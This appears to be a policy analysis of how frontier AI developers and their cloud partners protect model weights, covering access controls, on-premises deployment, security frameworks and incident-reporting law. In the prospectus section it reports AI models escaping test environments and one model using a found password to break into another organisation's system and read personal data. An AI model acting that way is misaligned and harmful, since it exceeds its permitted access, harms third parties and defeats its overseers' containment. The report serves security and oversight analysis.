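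Amazon's public account of how it protects weights on Bedrock is about Mantle, a system it launched in 2025 to run models. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Amazon left out every tool an operator could use to sign in to the machines. Mantle accepts only signed software updates, and Amazon uses attestation for the services that handle weights.

Mantle should stop many of the simplest thefts, because an administrator who can't sign in to a machine can't easily copy the weights from it. But Amazon's explicit guarantee in that post is about customer data. The post doesn't explain who can access the weights after a developer delivers them and before Mantle loads them, who holds the keys to the stored copies, or whether the developer can check the attestation itself.

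In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its security chief, Amy Herzog, has since credited Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". She gave no details that would let readers test this claim. NCC Group's independent review of Amazon's isolation system dates from 2023, before Mantle existed.

Developers have some say in how Bedrock handles their models. AWS's *Data retention* says that some developers require Amazon's staff to review customers' inputs and outputs as a condition of offering a model. Anthropic could have set similar conditions for its weights, but any such terms are private.

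When Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, Anthropic's documentation stated that the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure and that Azure provided access and billing. By contrast, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself on Azure, separately from ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API. Google runs Claude as a managed service on its own cloud.

A developer can therefore sell through a third cloud without giving that company a copy of the weights. If it wants the cloud's customers but worries about the cloud's staff, it can run the model itself and let the cloud handle billing. Some customers, however, buy through their cloud because they want their data to stay there.

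### Claude in customers' own buildings

In December 2026 Amazon and Anthropic made Claude available in customers' own data centres. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how companies in heavily regulated industries can run it there through a product called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the building, electricity and network connection. Amazon installs and runs the machines, which can use either Trainium chips or Nvidia GPUs. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early customer.

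Amazon says all processing takes place on the customer's premises, so the weights have to be there too. It also says neither Amazon nor Anthropic can see the customer's data. That reassures Akbank, but Anthropic faces the risk that someone at the customer's site might try to read the weights.

Amazon's isolation system should stop a customer's employee from copying the weights over the network. It is less certain to stop someone who opens a server, as the physical attacks on Intel and AMD machines in 2025 showed. Amazon decides who enters an ordinary cloud site, but a bank's data centre has the bank's own guards and technicians nearby, and a foreign government may be able to demand access. Each customer that buys the product also adds to the number of places to protect.

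The product includes Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. In a limited number of regions, it also includes Fable, which the Commerce Department temporarily restricted in June. Anthropic may have required extra locks, cameras or escorts at these sites, but Wheatley describes how customers' data is protected, not how the weights are.

### What Anthropic asks of its partners

Anthropic published rules for partners in its May 2025 report on ASL-3, the security standard at issue in the later dispute over its cloud providers. Partners must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's own. Their staff must prove their identity in more than one way and get only the access their role requires. More than one person has to review changes to code. Partners must also:

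- check that nobody has tampered with software or models
- keep systems logically separate
- guard against their own insiders
- keep audit logs
- test their defences with simulated attacks
- require approval for access to model deployments.

These requirements are sensible, and several would make theft by a single disloyal employee harder. But Anthropic listed types of controls without specifying how strong they must be. A company that vets every technician and one that only shows them a training video could both claim to have "insider threat protections". Anthropic also did not describe how it checks its partners or what happens if one falls short. It has since signed with much younger companies, including the week-old Volta, which cannot have had much time to put such controls into practice.

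Anthropic's own protections included more than 100 new controls. One of them, two-party control, requires any employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else to approve the request.

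Two-party control protects against people who go through Anthropic's system. A provider insider who reads a host machine's memory doesn't need Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic can't operate the control in an account that only Amazon can enter. The partners' own approval rules are therefore very important.

Anthropic also blocked unapproved programs on its employees' devices, required signed code changes and planted decoys for intruders. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range it expected in its policy. It acknowledged that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

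The report also mentions "technical implementation differences" between environments. These concern how Anthropic looks for and responds to dangerous uses of its models, rather than who can access the weights. They are still a drawback of using several clouds, because Anthropic has to implement the same safeguard in more than one way.

Outside auditors had examined Anthropic's initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also held several certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but these don't show that a company could stop a capable intelligence agency.

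### Restricted clusters for the most sensitive models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and improve the model's behaviour. Amodei described the decision as a precaution rather than a response to an incident.

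Anthropic has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is a step towards keeping the most dangerous models in a few places and serving the rest from many clouds. It suggests that Anthropic does not consider all its computing capacity equally safe, although it told investors that its software treats it as one pool.

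The value of this measure depends on which models count as "most sensitive", how many clusters there are and who runs them. No press account of the announcement gives these details. Two days after the announcement, Amazon and Anthropic offered Fable for use in customers' buildings. Anthropic may therefore not count Fable among its most sensitive models, or it may consider Amazon's machines restricted enough even in those buildings.

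Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own where it can. This removes suppliers that could leak information or pass on a malicious update. But software that only one company uses gets less testing than a widely used product. Anthropic also still has to rely on its providers' host machines and its chip makers' firmware.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) adds that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number could reflect a thorough search, a poor starting point or both, and it's hard to tell which without knowing how serious the issues were. At least some of the work is continuous, because every new program and cloud account can introduce flaws.

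Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so the second group is about 2 per cent of the company. That is a substantial shift for a business short of engineers, but the reports don't show how many of these staff will work on protecting model weights.

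Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check when training starts. It accepts that some delay probably did occur, because Anthropic also reported it in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The same doubt applies to the restricted clusters. Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could provide a check if their access extends to the providers' sites.

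### Security failures in the prospectus

Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed several failures during security tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four AI models Anthropic was testing with an outside partner got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The instructions were to disable web access, but an error left the environment connected to the internet.

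In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, obtained more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic informed the affected organisations, suspended some of its security tests and paused some of its riskier training.

These incidents show how a rule can fail where two companies' systems meet. Anthropic required an environment with no internet connection and did not get one. The draft SL5 standard relies on the same kind of isolation to protect weights. The incidents were not thefts of weights, however, and the partner was not described as a cloud provider.

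The length of the sessions also matters for egress limits, because these limits only delay a theft. At 10 megabits a second, an intruder who went unnoticed for 34 hours, the length of the longest session, could copy about 8 per cent of a two-terabyte model.

Anthropic also warned investors that people might get jobs at the company under false identities to steal information, or that outsiders might pressure its employees, according to CBS News. The same could happen at any of its cloud providers, where Anthropic does not do the hiring.

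### What OpenAI has described

OpenAI published an account of its research infrastructure in June 2024, when it relied almost entirely on Microsoft's cloud. Researchers logged in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. An internal program called AccessManager gave them only the permissions they needed, and more than one person had to approve access to the storage that held research weights. That storage had no direct connection to the internet. The research network could send data only to approved destinations. Internal and outside teams tested the network's defences.

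These protections closely resemble Anthropic's, but many depended on Microsoft, including its login service, in which Dirk-jan Mollema found a serious flaw in 2025. Adding Amazon or Oracle as a provider would not have removed that danger if OpenAI's staff still logged in through Microsoft.

A month before that account, OpenAI had also called on the industry to build better protection into AI hardware. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached a chip that could prove it was genuine, and data centres to isolate customers more strongly. Confidential computing on Nvidia's newest chips now offers much of what OpenAI asked for in 2024.

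OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, bases security requirements on what a model can do. The version published in April 2025 requires strong security controls for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability. For the next level, "Critical", OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework's examples of controls include limited access, continuous monitoring and independent audits.

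In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had become much stricter about security after concerns about foreign spying. The company kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection, required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

Four months later, OpenAI announced that its clusters at Amazon could serve ChatGPT and train its next generation of models. Amazon's machines may therefore hold the weights of unreleased models, which are more valuable to a rival than those of an older model. The announcement included general praise for Amazon's security but no conditions for protecting the weights.

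OpenAI may have changed its internal rules considerably since then. According to NDTV, it paused some training in 2026 after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and such an incident is a good reason to revise security.

### The two companies compared

Anthropic's statements in the table date from May 2025 to November 2026 and OpenAI's from May 2024 to November 2025, so OpenAI may since have adopted measures missing from its column.

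| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for partners | Controls equivalent to its own, from login checks to insider protections | Called for better isolation in 2024; its agreements' security terms are not public |
| Outside audit | Audits of its initial ASL-3 design, and several certifications | Outside teams tested its research systems; its framework lists independent audits |
| Limits on where unreleased weights go | Restricted clusters for the most sensitive models; providers not named | Research network limited to approved destinations in 2024; Amazon's clusters may train new models |
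| Notice of incidents | Reported contractors' misuse of models in a risk report, and test failures in its prospectus | Announced the Mixpanel leak a day after receiving the data; did not announce a 2023 intrusion |

In the 2023 intrusion, a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board that April. The public learned of the intrusion from The New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI's executives had decided not to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and appeared to have no links to a foreign government.

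Anthropic has not always disclosed incidents quickly either. It learned of the contractors' misuse in April 2026, but The Next Web drew its account from a later risk report. The public depended on both companies to judge for themselves what was worth reporting.

These statements don't show how many copies of the weights exist, which providers hold the most capable models, or whether and how quickly a provider has to tell the developer about a suspected theft. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of sites would help thieves. But a developer could publish the number of companies that hold its unreleased weights, or confirm that its contracts require prompt notice, without giving thieves much help.

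The statements also don't give a RAND security level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of the SL5 Task Force, informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Some were much further behind, and a few of the most advanced might have begun work on SL4. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. Her account suggests that developers then had serious weaknesses of their own, regardless of their providers' security measures.

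### What the law requires them to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size, although a public finding that it had broken its own rules might hurt it more.

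SB 53 lets developers describe their practices in general terms and remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they have to explain what type of information they removed and why. It doesn't require them to name their cloud providers, count copies of their weights or reach a particular level of protection.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Under the security part, each company has to define which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders. For unreleased weights, the recommended measures include a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, and confidential computing where appropriate.

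A register like that would resolve many of the questions about providers, but it is internal. Companies send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive security information. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public about how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their models among clouds.

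Anthropic also has duties as a listed company. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that require companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents to investors and state each year whether they have processes for managing risks from outside service providers. The rules cover systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so they can apply to a break-in at a cloud provider. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

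| Rule | What the company has to report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days after the company becomes aware | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
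| SEC rules for listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | The public |

If spies copied an unreleased model from one of the smaller clouds and nobody was hurt, SB 53's incident rule would not apply, and a report under the EU code would go to officials rather than the public. Anthropic would have to tell investors if it judged the theft important enough, unless the US Attorney General allowed a delay for reasons of national security or public safety. OpenAI would not have that duty while it remains private. All these reporting deadlines start only once the developer knows about the theft, and it may need the provider's logs to find out.
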